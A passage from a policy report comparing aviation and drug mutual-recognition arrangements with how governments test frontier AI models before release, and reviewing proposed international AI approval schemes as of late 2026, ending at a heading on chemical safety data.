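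The American directive does not automatically bind German owners, because the state of registry determines whether an aircraft remains airworthy (ICAO, 2011). EASA therefore has to decide whether to issue its own directive, although it normally accepts the FAA's remedy. The same happens in the other direction. EASA issued a directive on 5 June 2025, and by 10 July the FAA (2025) was inviting public comments on an American counterpart.

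EASA can also order repairs to an American aircraft even when the FAA considers them unnecessary. It should first consult the FAA and consider its written objections, but it may then go ahead. Foreign regulators need this freedom in case the state of design is slow to act. In 2019, for example, many of them grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did.

The rules for withdrawing a type certificate are less symmetrical. If the FAA revokes the certificate of an American design, EASA will revoke its own certificate for that design, but when EASA revokes the certificate of a European design, the FAA investigates and decides for itself whether to do the same.

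AI regulators could adopt the reporting duties without accepting one another's release approvals. If one country reported that criminals had found a way to misuse a model, its partners could restrict the hosted version and check the next release candidate for the same weakness, though they could do little about copies already downloaded.

### Comparison with drugs

The table sets the main aviation arrangements beside those for drugs.

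| Arrangement | What is accepted | Who may look again | Who can withdraw acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US agreement on drug factories | Inspection findings | Either side, by inspecting the factory itself in exceptional cases | Either side, by suspending recognition of an inspectorate |
| EU mutual recognition of drugs | Another member state's approval | A receiving state that sees a potential serious risk to public health | The Commission for all states, or one state temporarily in an emergency |
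| Visiting aircraft under Article 33 | Certificate of airworthiness | The country visited, by inspecting the aircraft and its papers | The country visited, if the requirements fall below ICAO's minimum |
| New aircraft type, US-EU | The first authority's findings on most of the design | The second authority, within its work plan | The second authority, by revoking its own certificate |
| Minor aircraft change, US-EU | The approval itself | The second authority, by auditing a sample later | The second authority, if it finds an unsafe condition |

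The FAA and EASA limit the second review more than drug regulators do. An American drug regulator may reconsider any part of a file that its European counterpart has already assessed, but an aviation authority needs a reason from an agreed list to do the same. Such limits may suit aviation better because engineers can often settle whether a part meets a written requirement by testing it, while a decision on a drug involves weighing its benefits against its side effects. Decisions on AI releases currently look more like drug decisions.

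### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American and European authorities have been reducing the second review for about a decade. A 2017 revision of their procedures provided for "increased acceptance of approvals without technical involvement" (Aviation Today, 2017). The current version, Revision 7, took effect in November 2023, and the two sides amended it on 10 June 2025 (FAA, *US-EU Safety Agreement*). The amendment was fairly modest. Among other changes, the FAA now recognises certain European parts made before their design was approved, provided the manufacturer replaces their provisional certificates before the aircraft enters service (FAA, *Technical Implementation Procedures*).

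A separate, more ambitious arrangement covers small aircraft. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, introduced a lighter process for gliders, balloons, and many small aeroplanes and helicopters. The authorities reissued its terms on 25 February 2026. The receiving authority reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data, and has two months to comment. It still deals with any new special conditions or methods of compliance, but leaves the other findings to the approving authority. Staff on each side record the problems they find in the manuals, and EASA's staff train in the FAA's particular expectations.

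The authorities eventually aim to accept low-risk aircraft automatically, which would require changing the US-EU agreement. They also intend to shorten their lists of safety emphasis items. When the receiving authority is confident that its partner understands an item and will apply it correctly, it can move the item to a second list of items that no longer trigger technical validation. AI institutes could extend trust gradually too, perhaps by accepting each other's hacking tests before their biology tests.

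At a conference in June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to work on faster approvals for advanced aircraft and automated flight decks, and to share more information on cyber threats and satellite navigation interference (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). So far they have committed to cooperate, but neither has promised to accept the other's approvals in these areas automatically.

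The low-risk process is only for aircraft of "conventional architecture", meaning those similar to types that both authorities have already certified by agreed methods. Electric and hybrid aircraft do not normally qualify, however small. By this standard, a new frontier model would need a full second review, since it can do things that earlier models could not and regulators have few agreed methods for testing it. A smaller model, well behind the frontier and similar to ones already in use, would be a better candidate for automatic acceptance.

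## Who tests AI models before release, and does any government accept another's result?

Several governments arrange tests of frontier models before release, but none has promised to accept another's results. The American and British testing institutes depend on developers to cooperate and have no power to stop a release. The institutes' agreements with one another cover methods, information and joint work. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model but does not approve models in advance. China's approval system covers services offered to its own public.

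### The American testing centre

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI has also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the current administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

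The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. The tests focus on national security risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If CAISI found that an unreleased model gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and other federal agencies. But the agreements are voluntary, so the developer would decide whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as is.

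Once a developer has published an open-weight model, CAISI can also test it without any agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models. These tests come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### The June 2026 executive order

In May 2026 President Trump withdrew an order on testing frontier models hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause under which the order creates no mandate, according to Just Security.

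Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models exceed it and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for this decision while it is still building the model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government. The public may get the model later than these partners.

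The order does not require a licence. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing new models. Officials therefore can't rely on the order to create a licensing scheme, but Congress could still create one, and agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

A foreign regulator would find it hard to recognise the result of this review. When the NSA designates a covered model, it judges how capable the model is at hacking, not whether the developer should release it. The tests are also classified. German drug authorities know what American inspectors look for in a factory, because both sides have published their manufacturing rules and compared them. A German AI regulator, by contrast, might learn that a model had crossed the American threshold without learning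 which tasks the testers used or how hard they had tried to remove the model's safeguards. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention foreign regulators.

### The exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August officials showed companies the framework the order had called for. The White House has not published it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close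 as possible to the release version.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. One reason may be that a voluntary scheme has little influence over the Chinese developers who make most of these models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, and that limits on their use were a separate matter. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared market dominance by a few closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

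The exclusion is still odd, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, because it seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most. American developers of open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry in August they were considering adding open-weight models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described the White House as preparing to do so. Officials could instead review an open-weight model only after a leap in its capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which draws on American press reports.

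The framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any of this has happened. The administration agreed in September to settle a lawsuit over access to government records but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the exemption still stands, the framework produces no result that another country could accept for an open-weight release. CAISI could fill part of the gap through its own agreements, but the five developers they cover don't include Nvidia, a leading American maker of open-weight models.

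### Voluntary review in practice

Some critics think the American review is already an approval system. In the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner points to events in the weeks after the June order. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light". The think tank often criticizes the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had asked for the limited launch.

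The argument is fairly convincing for hosted models from large American companies, which have good reason to cooperate with the government. But informal approval would be a poor basis for mutual recognition. The government has published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet and no reasons for its decision, so another country could not tell whether officials had found the model safe, secured their own computers against it, or changed their minds. A drug regulator relying on such an approval would have no assessment report to read.

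Private auditors may soon do some of the checking. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and agreed to a timetable in early December. Each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A foreign government would also want to know who had chosen the auditors and what standard they had applied. Medical device regulators avoid this problem by approving the auditors themselves.

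New York and California have passed their own laws on frontier models, though a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023. It is often the first foreign body to test a leading American model, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. However, it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release even if it finds a serious danger. Like CAISI, it can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after the model is published.

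Britain could easily lose its early access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

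Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. The institute had no legal right to see either model, so it could do nothing.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, the president's AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*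 (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

The developer's home government can reasonably test first. The FAA also takes the lead on American aircraft, but EASA can refuse to issue its own certificate if the FAA does not send what EASA needs. The British institute has no certificate to withhold, and it gets access when the developer is willing and Washington doesn't object. October's reversal did not give it a firmer right to access.

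The role of allies in the American framework also remains unclear. People briefed on it in August could not tell whether foreign governments would qualify as "trusted partners". Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unsettled whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any recognition agreement would have to settle this first, because a regulator without access to a model can't test it or check a partner's results.

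### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves most of the testing to developers. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models exceed. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

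The Act exempts developers of freely licensed open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A frontier open-weight model outside the American framework could therefore still face all the European safety duties.

The Act still does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. They promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each new model by about the time they release it, but they can release the model without waiting for the office to agree with the report.

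The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than the British institute's, but they are designed mainly for models already on the market. The Commission would have to act unusually quickly on an open-weight model, perhaps on the basis of the developer's early notification.

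The EU also plans a blueprint for testing models before deployment. It would be most useful to other countries if it specified how testers should try to remove safeguards and how to report the results, because their own institutes could then produce comparable evidence.

Under the AI Act, some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, may need an assessment by an independent body before sale. Bodies in another country may carry out these assessments for the European market if the EU has signed an agreement with that country. This is similar to how the EU and the United States accept the competence of each other's drug factory inspectors. There is no equivalent for general-purpose models. A developer could include CAISI's findings in its report to the AI Office, but the office could disregard them.

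### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This covers most chatbots. The company does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. The internet regulator then examines the filing and can reject it. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes government vetting of models, calls this a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use.

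The tests differ considerably from those in America and Britain. A technical document from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them involving political content, discrimination or violating other people's rights. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it was not supposed to answer. A national standard based on this document replaced it in November 2025.

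A model could easily pass these tests and still be good at hacking, or fail them for discussing Chinese history in a way that no British tester would consider dangerous. Even if China and Britain fully trusted each other's testers, neither would learn much from the other's results about the risks that concern it most. Before accepting each other's results, they would need to agree on common tests, perhaps only for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which both have reason to worry about.

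The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop models without offering such a service, so they are poorly suited to open weights. A company that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot must file the chatbot, but the filing is not official approval for people elsewhere to download the model. DeepSeek approves the release of weights separately, as an internal company decision.

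China uses one domestic assessment to shorten another. An application that calls a model already on file can go through a lighter registration with the local authorities. Under the 2024 document, companies that built services on someone else's model were also to choose one on file with the Chinese authorities, so a foreign government's approval would not have been enough.

### Agreements between the institutes

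The United States and the United Kingdom signed the first major agreement between testing institutes on 1 April 2024. Under this memorandum of understanding, the two institutes planned to align their scientific methods, exchange staff, share information about models and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They have since tested some models together before release. The memorandum covers both methods and results, but neither government has to accept the other's findings or act on them. Two years later, despite the memorandum, the White House asked developers to withhold models from Britain.

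Later agreements are similar. Britain agreed to work with Canada on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and signed a memorandum of cooperation with Singapore that November. Both agreements focus on research and methods. In autumn 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, under which CAISI would work more closely with their institutes on measurement and standards. Progress on the wider British deal stalled that December. None of these agreements makes one institute's result valid in another country.

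The broadest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its members renamed it in December 2025. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, though it has its own AI safety association that deals with foreign institutes. Members compare testing methods and share results from joint exercises, but they don't promise to accept one another's findings.

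Joint tests are easier for governments to agree to than recognition, because each institute can see how the work was done and draw its own conclusions. But they save less effort, since two institutes are still studying the same model. If the institutes divided the work instead, each would have to rely on tests it took no part in, and would need some assurance that the other was competent. Drug inspectorates get this assurance from PIC/S audits. The AI network has nothing comparable, and its members differ widely in budget, staff and access to unreleased models.

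The network's work is closer to ICH's harmonisation than to mutual recognition, but it is harder than ICH's in one respect. A drug has a known formula, as Just Security notes, and scientists can test it as a fixed compound, whereas a model consists of billions of numbers whose effects its makers only partly understand. The institutes are also trying to agree on how to measure models that change with every release.

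The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests before release | Power to block a release | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and national security agencies, if the developer agrees | None under the June order, though officials have delayed models by other means | Exempt from the August framework, as first presented |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | None | No special rules; the institute can test weights once they are public |
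| European Union | Mainly the developer | No approval in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Less paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk |
| China | Mainly the company offering the service, with checks by the internet regulator | Yes, for services offered to the public | The filing rules cover public services, not the publication of weights |

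## What international schemes for approving AI models have been proposed?

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and the Chinese government have proposed several international schemes for AI, but none would require one country to accept another's approval of a particular model. The closest is a plan for an international organisation that would certify national regulators. The heads of the leading American AI companies mostly want a strong American testing body, whose standards they hope other countries will later adopt.

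### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. Developers would deal with their own national regulator, and the organisation would judge whether that regulator was good enough. It would monitor companies itself only for governments that asked it to, mainly those that could not afford a testing agency.

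Under the scheme, a group of governments would first agree on minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold, a tenth of the level at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. If Canada adopted these rules, for example, the organisation would examine whether Canadian law met the standards and whether the Canadian regulator could enforce it. If both were true, it would certify Canada.

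Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. For example, if Japan were a member, a Canadian company that built hospital software on a model from an uncertified country could not sell that software in Japan. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.

Trade bans are costly for the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer that the others enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If Japan, for example, stopped enforcing the bans, it would lose its certificate and therefore its access to the other members' markets. This would make the scheme more durable but harder to start, and Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others could follow.

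The design borrows from three existing bodies. ICAO audits countries but leaves national authorities such as the FAA to act on the results by barring a country's airlines. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also audits its member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, checks whether a country's laws exist and whether they work in practice. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They admit that nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented, because it is hard to measure.

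Certification would resemble recognising a foreign inspectorate as competent. Japan would accept that Canada regulates AI properly, but it could still retest or refuse a Canadian model. Trager and colleagues describe a body that goes further. The International Electrotechnical Commission runs peer reviews of the organisations that test electrical products and does not let countries repeat the tests. Their own scheme has no such rule, but adding one would bring it much closer to mutual recognition.

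They also wrote little about open weights. Licensed companies would have to follow guidance on sharing their models, so a certified country could presumably stop a developer from publishing one. If an uncertified country allowed publication, the import bans would hurt businesses that built products on the model but would not affect a criminal who downloaded it.

### Enforcement through chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024. He proposed four institutions, partly modelled on those for nuclear energy:

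- **National regulation.** Companies would report large training runs in advance and might eventually need permission for them. A regulator would then decide, on the basis of independent tests, whether the finished model could go on release.
- **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set common standards and check that countries and companies followed them.
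- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material.
- **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool their money and chips to train frontier models together.

Belfield's proposal differs from the plan of Trager and colleagues mainly in that the agency would look at individual companies and data centres, and might one day inspect them. He regards this as a difference of degree. National regulators would still approve the models, and he does not propose that they accept one another's approvals.

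Enforcement is different, though, because it relies on control over the supply of advanced chips. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to ignore the agreement for long. Some steps in making them depend on a single company, and the main suppliers are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments could therefore cut off chip supplies to what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated.

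This approach suits open weights better than an import ban because it works before anyone has trained the model. A government that let its developers publish dangerous models would risk losing access to the chips needed to train more. But the agreement could not undo an earlier release, and Belfield expected China to remain outside the agency. He also conceded that the agreement would encourage smuggling, push excluded countries to make their own chips, and divide the world by which states are allowed to have a dangerous technology.

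The plan also assumes that only a few very rich companies can train frontier models, an assumption that looks weaker now. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot had an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Developers can also save a great deal of computation through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

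The joint project would leave almost no need for mutual recognition, because if allied governments trained all their frontier models together, they could also make each release decision together. However, the United States would lead the project, and Belfield himself rated it the least feasible way of building advanced AI, behind private and purely national projects.

### An American regulator that can refuse a model

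In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants legal protections against political favouritism, which would be important if the government could decide which companies' models were released.

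Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition with compatible safety standards. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to outsiders, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. This would harmonise standards, but each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a model approved in America might still need British approval. The proposal includes a power to refuse approval, modelled on the FAA's, but no equivalent of the agreements under which the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings.

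In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

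Hassabis says the rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A Chinese developer might therefore need American approval to reach American customers, even if its own government had approved the model. Other countries would not have to accept the body's decisions, though Hassabis hopes it would be a starting point for international standards.

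### The risk of regulatory capture

Critics of such schemes worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Hassabis's plan is particularly open to this objection because the industry would provide most of the money and the large laboratories would help develop the early tests. Those laboratories would also gain from any rule that kept a cheaper rival off the market.

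This could happen without anyone acting corruptly. Trager and colleagues point out that most people who know how to write technical standards for frontier AI are employed by a few companies, so any regulator will need their help. These experts might sincerely recommend the precautions their employers already take, such as monitoring users and closing accounts. An open-weight developer can't do either, so it could fail a test that its competitors had shaped.

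Hassabis's proposal includes some protection against industry influence. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests. Most small companies would be spared by the exemption for weaker models, but an open-weight developer would lose that exemption once its models could compete with those of the laboratories that fund the body. Limiting the industry's votes might be a better safeguard. Trager and colleagues cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power.

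Capture of a tester would do more damage under mutual recognition. If one country's tester unfairly failed a model, the developer could still apply elsewhere, but if twenty countries had agreed to follow that tester, the model would be shut out of all twenty. Likewise, if the tester were too lenient with a company that helped fund it, all twenty would accept the undeserved approval.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Altman's forum

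OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) calls for Congress to make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI would recommend precautions, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Under this system, a company could release a model that CAISI considered dangerous if it publicly explained why. If the model were open-weight, the company could not undo the release. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models without a "recognized safety evaluation", which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. It does not specify whether a foreign institute's evaluation would count.

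The blueprint includes real mutual recognition in one area, audits. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and common standards would make these audits "interoperable" across jurisdictions. One audit report on OpenAI could then satisfy both American and European regulators, much as one audit of a medical device manufacturer already satisfies regulators in several countries. However, these audits would check whether a company follows its safety procedures, and a company that follows them can still build a dangerous model.

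In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models. He left open how the forum would enforce its standards. Analysts at the Brookings Institution argued that week that governments should accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

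Access to American models would be the forum's main inducement, and it would give Washington considerable power over the other members. A government that had built its hospitals' software on an American model would find it hard to disagree with the forum's leader. In June, American export controls had already led Anthropic to withdraw two models briefly. Later that year, the White House asked for new models to be kept from Britain's testers, which showed that even a close ally could lose access.

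Supporters could reply that the United States already has this power and that a forum with agreed rules might restrain it, but this would be true only if the rules also bound the American government. Open-weight models would also weaken the forum, because a country that can download a nearly equivalent Chinese model has less reason to follow American rules in return for access.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

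In July 2026, after Moonshot's success, American newspapers reported that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

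The signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders against hackers need models as good as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas.

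Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop terrorists or foreign hackers, because it would be unlikely to apply to them. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

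He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. With a good enough model, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while a vaccination campaign takes years even when it goes well. Both sides are partly guessing. The signatories' argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a defender can repair a software flaw as soon as a model finds it.

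Many open-source developers did not believe Amodei. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and pointed out that it had never released one. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) argued that Anthropic's demands amount to a ban. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said that an outright ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies that use open models, including many models from outside China.

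The critics' best argument is that the same rules would affect hosted and open-weight models differently. If two models were equally good at biology, the hosted one might pass because its provider blocks dangerous questions and watches for misuse, while the open-weight one might fail because testers must assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. If every capable open-weight model failed for this reason, the test would in effect ban them.

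Amodei could fairly reply that the models got different results because they carry different risks. He wants to use tests to determine how dangerous open-weight models are, and he mentions new training methods that may make them safer. A regulator could also reduce the unfairness by judging each model on its marginal risk. But the passing standard will matter more to open developers than whether the regulator calls the rule a test or a ban.

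Amodei and the signatories agree that one country's restrictions have limited value. The signatories fear that developers will move abroad. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has no interest in helping terrorists make them. Trager and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep smaller groups from threatening them with open models.

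### China's organisation

China already has its own international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026).

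Any state may join WAICO. It had 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The United States, Britain and the members of the EU have not joined. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the international network of AI testing institutes, so it could in principle share ideas from each with the other.

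WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, but it does not approve models. Its priorities are training people, sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. It also intends to harmonise technical standards and support open-source development, according to RCC. It cannot stop a member from releasing an open-weight model, and its largest member benefits from such releases.

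Critics suspect that WAICO will spread Chinese standards under a neutral name. Many members have little AI expertise, and SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European organisations, considers it an open question whether they will shape the rules or simply adopt China's. The worry about Altman's forum is similar, because in both cases the country that supplies the technology would have the most influence over the standards. However, WAICO gives its members formal seats on a council, which Altman has not yet promised.

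### Who would approve, and who would have to accept

The table compares the proposals. For Amodei's and Hassabis's plans, it shows the American regulator, because neither plan describes in detail how an international version would work.

| Proposal | Who approves a model | What other countries must accept | Enforcement | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation | Each country's regulator | The certification of a country's regulatory system | Trade bans on uncertified countries | Guidance on sharing models, with few details |
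| International AI Agency and chip agreement | Each country's regulator | The agency's finding on whether a country complies | Refusal to sell advanced chips | Pressure on developers through their chip supply |
| Amodei's FAA-style regulator | The US government, after outside testing | Nothing | Power to block or reverse a release | Same tests as closed models |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Nothing | Exclusion from the US market | Same tests as closed models, whatever the country of origin |
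| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation | Possibly company audits that meet common standards | Public reporting, penalties and limits on federal use | No separate rules |
| Altman's forum | Unclear | The forum's standards, in return for access | Loss of access to AI | Unclear |
| WAICO | Nobody | Nothing yet | None | Support for open-source development |

The International AI Organisation and OpenAI's audits come closest to mutual recognition, but neither covers the decision to release a model. Hassabis's and Altman's plans depend on one dominant country. Under Hassabis's plan, a British regulator could treat an American pass as evidence, but it would have no say in the test and no promise that Americans would accept a British pass in return.

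Other countries might still come to accept an American pass without any agreement. Trager and colleagues describe how large technology companies followed the EU's privacy rules to keep European customers, after which many other countries adopted similar laws. If every major developer needed an American pass, smaller governments might stop running their own tests. This would depend on how much developers wanted American customers. A Chinese company that gives away its model weights and earns its money at home could publish them without the pass.

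## Can one country rely on another's safety tests of an open-weight model?

A country that would never accept a foreign approval might still accept foreign test results and make its own decision. Governments already do this for chemicals and, up to a point, for computer security products. AI tests are harder to share because scores depend heavily on how testers grade and count results, and because a test of an open-weight model has to cover the ways users might later modify it. Other countries could rely much more easily on a finding that a model is dangerous than on a finding that it is safe.

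### Chemical safety data

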